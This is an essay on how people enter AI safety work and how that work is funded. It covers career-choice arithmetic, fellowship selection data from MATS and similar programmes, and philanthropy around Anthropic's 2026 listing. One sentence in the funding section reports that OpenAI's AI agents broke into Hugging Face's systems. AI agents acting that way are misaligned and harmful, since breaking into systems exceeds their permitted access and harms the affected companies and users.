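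Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do a job compared with other people who might do it. A poor mathematician may be an excellent lobbyist, so 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists paths in policy, computer security, hardware, advocacy and grantmaking as well as research. The charity does not think everyone should work on AI, since someone with a strong fit for another problem may do more good there.

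Career capital is the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful later. Building it can justify taking a job that does little good at first. The argument weakens if advanced AI is close, because there is less time to use what one has gained.

Replaceability is about who would do the job otherwise. If Ana takes a post, the employer loses whatever the runner-up, Ben, would have done in it, Ben does something else, and Ana gives up her own next-best option:

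Ana's counterfactual impact = (Ana's work in the post − Ben's work in the post) + what Ben does instead − what Ana would have done instead

Suppose Ana would do 100 units of good a year in a safety job, and 15 by staying in an ordinary software job and donating. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

| The runner-up | Ben in the post | Ben instead | Ana's impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good, and leaves the field if rejected | 95 | 0 | 100 − 95 + 0 − 15 = −10 |
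| Nearly as good, and takes another safety job | 95 | 40 | 100 − 95 + 40 − 15 = +30 |
| Much weaker, and leaves the field | 50 | 0 | 100 − 50 + 0 − 15 = +35 |
| Does not exist, so the post stays empty | 0 | 0 | 100 − 0 + 0 − 15 = +85 |

Ana is equally good at the job in every row, but the effect of her taking it ranges from slightly harmful to very valuable. Career capital could turn the first result from a loss of 10 into a gain of 10, if a year in the job would improve Ana's later work by 20 units more than it would have improved Ben's.

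Ana cannot tell how strong the runner-up, Ben, is. She cannot infer this from a long list of applicants, since many of them may be unsuitable, as employers who use the job board have found. The employer can compare the two, but has little reason to care what either would do elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to recruiters. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker argues that someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety almost doubles their own impact, but this is true only if the friend would otherwise have stayed out of the field. A colleague whose endorsement appears in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* benefited from a grant and a fellowship but would probably have found AI governance eventually without them. Recruiters can claim credit only for the time such a person saved, which is much less than a whole career.

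### The 2025 change of focus

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still advising on many others. In early 2025 it decided to focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The charity's *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives the reasons: AGI could come soon, there was still time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed, and few people were working on the risks. 80,000 Hours kept its old material online but did not expect to publish new articles on unrelated subjects for the foreseeable future. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them.

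The original announcement called AGI by 2030 plausible. In early 2026 staff changed the wording to "within the next decade", explaining that they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. The focus stayed the same, and 80,000 Hours (2026) lists its concerns as AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse.

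Many readers objected when 80,000 Hours posted the announcement on the EA Forum. One, who worked full-time on AI, thought that a charity that appeals to people's general wish to do good should not commit itself to a single cause. The reader also cited survey results in which about 30 per cent of effective altruists said they would not have joined if the movement had neglected their top cause. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the charity, conceded that the change "could definitely be a mistake", because the charity might be misjudging the danger, and might lose part of its audience or damage the wider movement. But she wanted organisations to act on their beliefs, and the staff's beliefs had changed.

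Another critic accused the charity of declaring the search for the best cause finished. Koehler replied that any organisation trying to do good has to aim at some intermediate goal. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked the charity to commit in advance to returning to a broad focus if progress in AI slowed by a stated amount. The announcement had promised only to look for signs that the strategy was failing. The request looks more reasonable now that staff have moved their own forecast to a later date.

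The risk of losing part of the audience matters most for recruitment. Those who credited 80,000 Hours in the 2023 survey had found it when it still advised on many causes, and some of them may have arrived with no interest in AI. The same is largely true of the 59 per cent of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey who called the charity important to their getting involved. (Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 1,850 people answered that survey's questions on causes.) These results show that the broad approach worked. The narrower one may reach people who worry about AI but have never cared for effective altruism. The success of the videos suggests that there are plenty of them, though the charity suspects that its podcast's YouTube audience is less engaged than its other listeners.

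By late 2026 the charity was also addressing people who would never work in the field. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) accepts that most people cannot switch to working on AI risk full-time, and suggests seven projects for them that might make politicians take the issue more seriously.

### Whether students can judge the argument

Much of this recruitment happens early in life, which has led to the complaint that organisers steer students towards a conclusion before the students can judge it. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and 9 per cent had heard of them by 16. A first-year student may know little about machine learning or moral philosophy. People who already accept the argument choose the readings and lead the discussion, and a student who agrees may also gain friends, free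 trips and a job. Students who disagree can stop coming, so those who remain hear fewer objections.

Organisers reply that they want people to think the questions through, and that the people they reach are glad to have been reached. Shlegeris thinks the world is better prepared for advanced AI because of past efforts to get people thinking carefully about it. Respondents to the 2020 survey thought, on average, that it would have been best to hear the ideas at 16, four years earlier than they did. Some recruits also reject parts of what they hear. Aric Floyd, who hosts 80,000 Hours' videos, left a 2022 workshop convinced that AI safety mattered but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to achieve it.

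Recruits' wish that they had started younger is weak evidence, because these are people who accepted the argument. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its survey collected very little information about those who turned away. Floyd's doubts are better evidence that recruits can think for themselves, but he too ended up working on AI risk.

Being open about the aim answers part of the complaint. Jess Binksmith, replying to critics for 80,000 Hours, hoped that an explicit focus on AGI would make its views on the most pressing problems clearer to readers. Students who open a site about AI careers at least know its aim, but this does less to ensure that they hear opposing views. One listener, commenting on *Changes to the 80k podcast*, asked for more guests who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI, such as the AI researchers François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. The grantmaker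 at Coefficient Giving concedes that recruitment can misrepresent ideas, alienate possible allies and empower people who do harm, but still thinks the benefits have substantially outweighed the damage.

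## Training programmes and how they choose people

Someone who decides to work on AI safety after a reading group or a podcast can rarely go straight into a job, because employers mostly want people who have already done research in the field. Several nonprofits, and now AI companies, run programmes that give newcomers this experience. An applicant might start with a short online course, move on to technical training or a part-time project, and then apply for a paid research fellowship under a mentor.

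| Programme | What it involves | Pay | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Online course of 25 to 40 hours | None | Under half |
| SPAR | Part-time project, 5 to 20 hours a week | None | About 18% |
| ARENA | Four to five weeks of technical training in London | Travel and lodging only | 5% |
| MATS | 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London | $1,600 a week, plus housing | 6% |
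| Anthropic Fellows | Four months of research | $3,850 a week | About 1.6% |

### Courses and technical training

BlueDot Impact is a common starting point. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and has since trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. Most begin with a course called AGI Strategy, which covers what drives progress in AI, what could go wrong and who controls its development. Participants do the reading, then discuss it in groups of six to eight.

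Anyone can read the course materials without applying. Successful applicants also get people to discuss them with, advice, a network of alumni and the chance of a grant. In 2022 the organisers offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, but BlueDot now turns down more than half. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?* says that an impressive CV is not enough, because reviewers look for people who are already writing, building things or talking to people in the field. In every round, dozens of applicants give their plan as "apply for fellowships", which BlueDot considers too vague.

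ARENA teaches the engineering that technical safety research requires. For its eighth round, it received 571 applications and made 30 offers. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. Twelve participants had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. The course is meant to prepare people for fellowships, but it is about as hard to get into as MATS. Anyone can work through its curriculum online.

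SPAR matches applicants with mentors for part-time research projects and does not require research experience. Each mentor decides whom to take, so an applicant's chances depend heavily on the project. In autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13 per cent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33 per cent of those who applied to six to ten. The people who applied to more projects may have been stronger candidates, but applying to more projects would raise their chances even if they weren't. Eight applications with a 5 per cent chance each give a one-in-three chance of at least one success.

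The 18 per cent in the table comes from *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025). Yeedrag nearly missed out on a place at SPAR, which first sent a rejection from all five projects. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then got in touch, surprised by the result. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, which the organisers corrected only because someone asked.

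### Mentored fellowships

MATS is the largest of the research fellowships, with 631 alumni by August 2026. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project and meet their mentor, often a researcher at an AI company or a safety organisation, for at least an hour a week. A research manager helps them plan and deal with obstacles. The stipend for winter 2027 is $19,200, up from $15,000 in summer 2026, and MATS also covers housing, travel and weekday meals. Thirty per cent of the alumni MATS surveyed in 2024 said they would have come without a stipend.

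Fellows can then apply to stay for another six or twelve months. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions* puts the recent success rate at about 80 per cent. After the summer 2025 programme, 75 of 98 fellows stayed on.

The Anthropic Fellows Program, which began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, is closer to a long job trial. In its advertisement for the mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic looked for people interested in working there full-time and said that over 40 per cent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. The program pays more than twice as much as MATS, but fellows must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, whereas MATS arranges US visas.

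Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, handles Anthropic's applications. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites a LessWrong guide's estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants. Constellation also runs its own programme, the Astra Fellowship, which Larkin describes as five months in Berkeley at $8,400 a month, for people who want to move into AI safety full-time or found an organisation. Astra does not require experience in AI safety.

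### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS's advice to applicants gives an acceptance rate of 4 to 7 per cent, and the guide Larkin cites gives 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes in general. The best figures come from 31 analyses of its own selection that MATS made in May 2026. One of them, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, covers the summer 2026 cohort.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
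|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got an interview or a work test | 519 | 24% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The acceptance rate was therefore 5.7 per cent if it means offers, or 4.9 per cent if it means the 108 people who accepted one. The chances also varied by subject. Of those who expressed interest in empirical research, 6.4 per cent got an offer from some mentor, compared with 2.2 per cent for computing infrastructure. (Applicants could choose several subjects.)

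MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives a higher rate because it counts only people who completed an application and gave their gender. It records how many of them met the mentors' standard, which is not quite the same as getting an offer.

| Cohort | Applicants counted | Met the standard | Women among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 47 (9%) | 24% |
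| Summer 2025 | 845 | 56 (7%) | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 700 | 68 (10%) | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 107 (8%) | 31% |

MATS accepted 77 people for winter 2024–25 and filled 108 places in summer 2026, an increase of 40 per cent, while the number of applicants in the table more than doubled. Women did about as well as men in every cohort, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In summer 2026, applicants began by describing their background and motivation, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. For people who wanted to do empirical research, the model then helped to produce a score:

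score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research part of an applicant's score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was only remotely related. If two applicants both earned 4 points on every part before this adjustment, but one had studied language models and the other butterflies, the first would score 4 and the second 3.2 solely because of the subject of their past research.

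People with high scores then applied to particular mentors, who read the applications, held interviews, set tests and ranked the candidates they wanted. Applicants also ranked the mentors, and 37 per cent of those who accepted a place went to their first choice, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

Applying takes a lot of time. For winter 2027, MATS required two long answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees, and told applicants to set aside a few hours. If 2,200 applicants took three hours each, they would spend 6,600 hours in total, more than three years of full-time work for one person. That excludes the later coding assessment, which takes another three to five hours. MATS uses a language model to assess applications, and it may disqualify people who use one to write their applications.

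MATS (2026) also checked how well it selected fellows by comparing applications from several cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave. The applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. But MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. If the test kept out weak programmers, the fellows might all have programmed well enough that the differences between them did not matter. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. MATS's analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

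### What improves an applicant's chances

Research skill counts for half the score in empirical work, and a publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts. Many of the other advantages come from already knowing the field or people in it.

MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of the 250 applicants who named a referee at an AI safety organisation, against 7.2 per cent of everyone else. Applicants with a referee from an unrelated industry did worst, at 4.4 per cent. The advantage partly reflects other strengths, since someone with a safety researcher as a referee has probably done safety research. But a newcomer needs to work with somebody in the field to get such a reference, which is a good reason to do SPAR before MATS.

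MATS also selects for commitment to its mission. It describes its only goal as reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and it wants people who share that goal rather than those after "a general career in AI". This is reasonable for a charity whose training would be just as useful to someone making AI more powerful. But commitment is hard to measure. MATS asked applicants to rank risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8 per cent of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Most of that gap arose before the mentors saw the applications.

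The score measures agreement with MATS more directly than sincerity. A regular reader of LessWrong could probably guess the preferred order, while someone who had thought hard about AI but feared a different danger would lose points. MATS has considered going further, and a memo by Chris Ackerman argues for stricter filtering of fellows who are about to graduate. But applicants who had attended more AI safety programmes did barely better than the rest, so MATS is not simply rewarding attendance.

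Applying to MATS again seems to help. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-timers, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. MATS attributes most of the gap to the early stages, but among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, those who had applied before were still almost twice as likely to be ranked. Returning applicants may have improved in the meantime, or people who came close the first time may have been more likely to reapply.

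### Where alumni go

MATS's figures for its alumni look excellent. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 78 per cent of those who replied were doing alignment work. But only 72 people replied, which was 46 per cent of the alumni. There were therefore about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were in alignment work and 85 did not answer. The true share depends on what those 85 were doing:

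if none of them were in alignment work: 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36 per cent

if all of them were: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90 per cent

Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in alignment work as those who did, the share would be 57 per cent. The 78 per cent is made up of 49 per cent who had a job or an internship and 29 per cent who were doing research independently, which can mean living on a short grant.

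Later figures are similar. In 2025 MATS reported that 80 per cent of alumni who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security. By August 2026 the figure was 75 per cent for those who had finished before 2026. Both figures appear in advertisements for the programme, which give no response rate.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, and 123 of about 450 replied. The results are hard to interpret because MATS's table shows 83 to 100 per cent of each cohort working at an AI safety organisation, but the summary beneath it gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more. The table also shows at least half of every cohort at a frontier AI company, so many people must be counted in both categories. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

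Even a perfect survey would not show what the programme had caused. MATS accepts about one applicant in seventeen, partly for their skill and commitment to AI safety, and many of those people would have entered the field anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, such as the 63 on the waiting list in summer 2026. If 80 per cent of fellows and 60 per cent of those on the waiting list went on to work in AI safety, the programme's estimated effect would be about 20 percentage points rather than 80.

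Alumni's opinions give some idea of the difference MATS made. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought a research agenda like theirs would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A stronger CV may add less to what the field can do than better skills, since it may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another.

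BlueDot Impact has tried more directly to estimate its effect. Of the 342 people it accepted in 2022, 18 were already working on AI safety, and by early 2024, 123 were. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. BlueDot claimed only to have helped these 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them, but believed that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. On this estimate, the course changed the careers of about one in seventeen of the people accepted. The estimate is still a guess, though it is more modest than BlueDot's current claim that 25 per cent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months.

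### Too many researchers

Most of these programmes train researchers, but many people in the field think that other workers are scarcer. In 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for students not yet at university, described spending six months applying for fellowships without success. The graduate then counted more than 20 full-time training fellowships, only about three of them for people who did not want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2 per cent of applicants. Yet in a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit.

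The critic argued that the programmes effectively choose the field's managers and campaigners by their talent for research. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been an outstanding lobbyist, but sees no obvious way to become one. A researcher who has been through MATS can move into management with proof of commitment that an experienced manager from outside the field lacks.

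A person who hires for AI safety jobs disagreed with part of this. They would rather teach a researcher to manage than teach a manager enough about AI to set priorities, and they had hired several people with few visible ties to effective altruism. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation and seen them all drop out. This is a good argument for promoting researchers to lead research teams, but a much weaker one for filling press or fundraising jobs with researchers.

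Organisations also have a practical reason to take on more trainee researchers than trainee administrators. A weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, whereas a mistake with payroll or visas can harm the whole organisation.

The programmes have started to respond by covering a wider range of work. In autumn 2026 MATS introduced a track for founders and field-builders and moved from two cohorts a year to three. Its winter 2027 round has tracks for biosecurity and systems security. GovAI promised in its *Annual Report 2025* to adapt its talent programmes to careers outside research and policy, and its summer 2027 fellowships include a London track for communications, operations and programme management as well as policy. Larkin lists M3, a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals. People who wanted to work in government already had other routes, such as the Horizon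 fellowships.

### One fellowship after another

Fellowships can also lead mainly to more fellowships. MATS advises applicants to try SPAR or ARENA first, and ARENA advertises that its alumni have gone on to MATS. TARA, which teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays in cities across Asia and the Pacific, reports that 9 of 15 graduates it tracked had found "a fellowship or AI safety role" within a year. Someone who went from TARA to MATS and then into the MATS extension would count as a success for both programmes without having found a permanent job.

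This may be a sensible way to learn, since a doctorate takes longer, often pays worse and doesn't guarantee a job either. But this route is harder on people who need a stable income. One MATS alumnus said in the 2024 survey that they had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that they would make much difference. Another said the programme had left them feeling they had no place in the community.

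MATS now offers a longer residency, lasting 6 to 24 months, for people with their own research agendas. It pays between $155,000 and $285,000 a year, which makes it much more like a job, but it takes at most 30 people a year.

Most applicants never get a fellowship. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes that programmes stop sending the same letter to everyone they reject. Programmes would instead tell people who narrowly missed a place that they had been good enough, and direct others to a course to fill the gaps in their skills. SPAR already tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places. MATS encourages people to reapply and does not hold earlier attempts against them.

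### Experienced professionals

Mid-career workers face a different problem, because AI safety employers may not know how to judge achievements in other fields. In interviews published in 2026, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and operations called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One applied to manage a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven felt at some point that they could not keep trying. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting a family.

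Many found it hard to tell what employers were looking for. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether a candidate had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the community's vocabulary. Someone who had spent that time running a government department instead would do badly on such questions, however much they cared about the danger from AI. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid for the work.

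Employers also had complaints. One received 670 applications for a single post. Others found that applicants could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, or that people with impressive careers in operations did poorly on a trial task. The interviews probably make finding work look harder than it is, because most of the career-changers came forward after reading an earlier article about recruitment problems. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found work from those still looking.

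New programmes for experienced professionals have filled up quickly. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day introduction, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob explains in *Lateral Workshop Applications* that the organisers expanded the workshop but still rejected most applicants, including some they had wanted to accept.

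## Grants, salaries and company shares

MATS pays its fellows and ARENA houses its students, so both depend on outside funding. For most of the field's history, that funding has come from a handful of donors, whose preferences influence which jobs exist and how long they last. AI companies compete for the same people by offering higher pay, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 has made some of its employees rich enough to become large donors too.

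### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to organisations and individuals preparing for very advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. That is about $9 million a month. Coefficient spends far more on other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

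Its share of AI safety spending is hard to calculate, because companies and governments also fund much of the work and rarely publish how much they spend. It is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Its name appeared in the acknowledgments of safety papers at the leading conferences twelve times as often as that of the next philanthropic funder.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, uses Redwood Research to show what a single large grant can pay for. Redwood runs on $36 million from Coefficient, about as much as Coefficient gave the whole field in four months of 2024 and 2025. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood could help because Coefficient had been paying for a team with the right skills.

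Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving also looks for people to start organisations that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This might suit an experienced manager with no research record, for whom the fellowships offer almost nothing. But Coefficient also decides which founders to back, and someone it turns down has few other places to ask for millions of dollars.

### Smaller funders and personal grants

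Other funders include the Long-Term Future Fund, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several newer foundations. Some invite proposals on a set subject. In autumn 2026, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis expected the first application to take less than an hour, and promised a reply within about four weeks and a final decision within eight.

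A funder can steer research in this way without ordering anyone to change topics. A political scientist who had planned to study American regulation might well study South Korea instead if grants were available for that work.

Some funders offer more than cash. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* advertises grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to people who want to work there in person. Working at a hub helps lone researchers find colleagues, but the offer is less useful to those who can't move.

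Coefficient and the Long-Term Future Fund also make grants to individuals who want to study or change careers. Suppose a hospital statistician who wants to move into AI governance asks for $40,000 to cover six months without a salary. She explains what she will study, what she hopes to write and which jobs she might then apply for. If the funder agrees, she can leave the hospital without spending her savings. After six months she should have some written work and perhaps a referee in the field. If nobody has hired her by then, she needs a second grant and may have to ask the same people for it.

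The grant lets someone without rich parents or a well-paid partner afford the move. The grantmaker also takes the role that an employer or university department would usually have, but doesn't offer a long contract.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large donor. Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the Future Fund, which opened in February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Its staff resigned together on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

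Anyone who had left a job because of a promised grant now had neither the job nor the grant. People who had already received their money might have to return it, because the lawyers for a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made shortly before it failed. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return about $27 million. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

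Most grantees could not have detected the fraud, but they could have noticed how much depended on the value of one company. The usual remedy is to have several donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. This lesson was hard to apply in AI safety, because the loss of the Future Fund left the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

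### What the jobs pay

The average doctoral student in computer science gets roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. The table below assumes a stipend of $50,000, which would put the OpenAI salary at about $250,000, and compares both with rates that programmes advertised in 2026. Fellowships last for months, so their totals for longer periods are extrapolated from the advertised rates.

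| Position | Rate of pay | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $50,000 a year (assumed) | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| MATS fellow | $1,600 a week, plus housing | $83,200 | $416,000 |
| Astra fellow | $8,400 a month | $100,800 | $504,000 |
| MATS resident with own research agenda | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | $155,000 to $285,000 | $775,000 to $1.4 million |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week | $200,200 | $1 million |
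| OpenAI technical staff, median | Five times the stipend | $250,000 | $1.25 million |

The cost of choosing the doctorate over the company job depends on the stipend and the number of years:

difference = (5 × stipend − stipend) × years = 4 × $50,000 × 5 = $1 million

With a stipend of $40,000, the loss would be $800,000. A doctorate may lead to better-paid work later, which would recover some of the loss. But someone who expects AI to do most intellectual work within a few years has little reason to count on those later earnings.

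The MATS residency, a non-profit research post suited to established researchers, pays between $95,000 a year less and $35,000 a year more than the OpenAI median assumed here. Few posts outside the companies pay this much, but the salary gap is much smaller for people who get one than for students.

Shares make a far larger difference. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion of their shares to charity. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the giving programme, so the average participant has pledged about $8.7 million, which a doctoral student on $50,000 a year would need 174 years to earn. A few early employees probably account for much of the total, and most participants will have pledged less than the average.

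### Anthropic's listing and the pledges

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff had already promised large amounts of stock to charity.

| Donor | Promise | Value at $83 a share | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 80% of their own shares | $112 billion | Undecided |
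| Anthropic | 5% of the company, placed in a fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees | Shares pledged through the giving programme | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic | Matching shares for employees' gifts | $46 billion | Follows the employees' gifts |

The last two values scale down TechCrunch's estimates, which assumed a price of about $95.

The founders have made the largest pledge. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, and four-fifths of those would be worth $112 billion at $83 each. But their pledge is also the weakest, because Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money.

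Anthropic's founders can also give away most of their wealth without giving up much power. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A founder who keeps only 2 per cent of their original shares still helps decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint a majority of the board, which limits the founders' control.

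The company's own fund has firmer backing, because Anthropic has already transferred the shares. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic owns the fund outright and says this lets it switch between forms of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Possible uses include large gifts to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic's example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

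Anthropic employees have a strong incentive to give. The company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one share for every one that newer staff donate, so a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of stock sends $4 million to charity. Other shareholders bear part of the cost, Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, citing company accounts that record the giving as a non-cash expense.

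Most of these donors cannot give yet. Staff may have to wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, to sell or donate most of their shares, though the restriction could end sooner if the company publishes its first-quarter results before then. The founders may have to wait up to a year, with some of their shares released about halfway through. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. These funds do not have to pay out a minimum amount each year, so money donated in May might not pay anyone's salary for years.

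Nobody knows how much of the money will reach AI safety. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), but the movement also has other causes. AI workers have already given $40 million to help farm animals (Fore, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, 2026). Still, even a small share would transform the field. One per cent of the promises in the table, excluding the founders', is about $1.4 billion, nearly seven times what Coefficient gave in almost two years.

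Spending that money well would be difficult. A field with one or two thousand workers could spend several times its usual budget only by hiring very fast or paying the same people more, and experienced research managers take years to train. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

### More donors, but a shared risk

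Anthropic's newly rich employees could end AI safety's dependence on Coefficient. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, and does not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in spending it. Researchers rejected by Coefficient might then have dozens of other donors to approach.

Those donors would all be exposed to the same industry, however. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen suspects that two existing donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals would lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher themselves.

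Suppose a charity has five donors, each with a 10 per cent chance of having to stop giving. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all five donors is one in 100,000. If the donors all hold AI shares and would all have to stop giving after the same crash, the chance is one in ten, so the number of donors alone does not show how safe the charity is.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes calculates that the promises from the company and its employees were worth $12 billion less at that close than TechCrunch had estimated on the first day.

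Even after a crash, the field could have more money than it had before the boom. If everything in the table lost 80 per cent of its value, about $50 billion would remain, six times what Coefficient has given to all causes since 2014. The organisations in most danger would be those that had hired staff in expectation of the full amount. Another of Chen's commenters thought the loss might matter less than it seemed, because a crash would probably slow AI progress and make the work less urgent, but researchers could still lose their income.

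Stan also points out that the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what investors think those companies are worth. An organisation that depends on donated Anthropic shares has a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well. In principle, it could reduce its own income by publishing a sufficiently damaging finding about the company.

### Freedom and dependence

The best argument for all this money is that it lets capable people do work that nobody else would pay for. Joe Carlsmith describes such work in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019, hoping for a chance to work out what to think about AI, and spent almost seven years on questions such as how soon advanced AI might come and whether it might seek power. He also wrote his own philosophy, with fewer constraints than he would have had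 in a university. Few philosophy departments would have given a young academic that much time for a subject most academics then dismissed.

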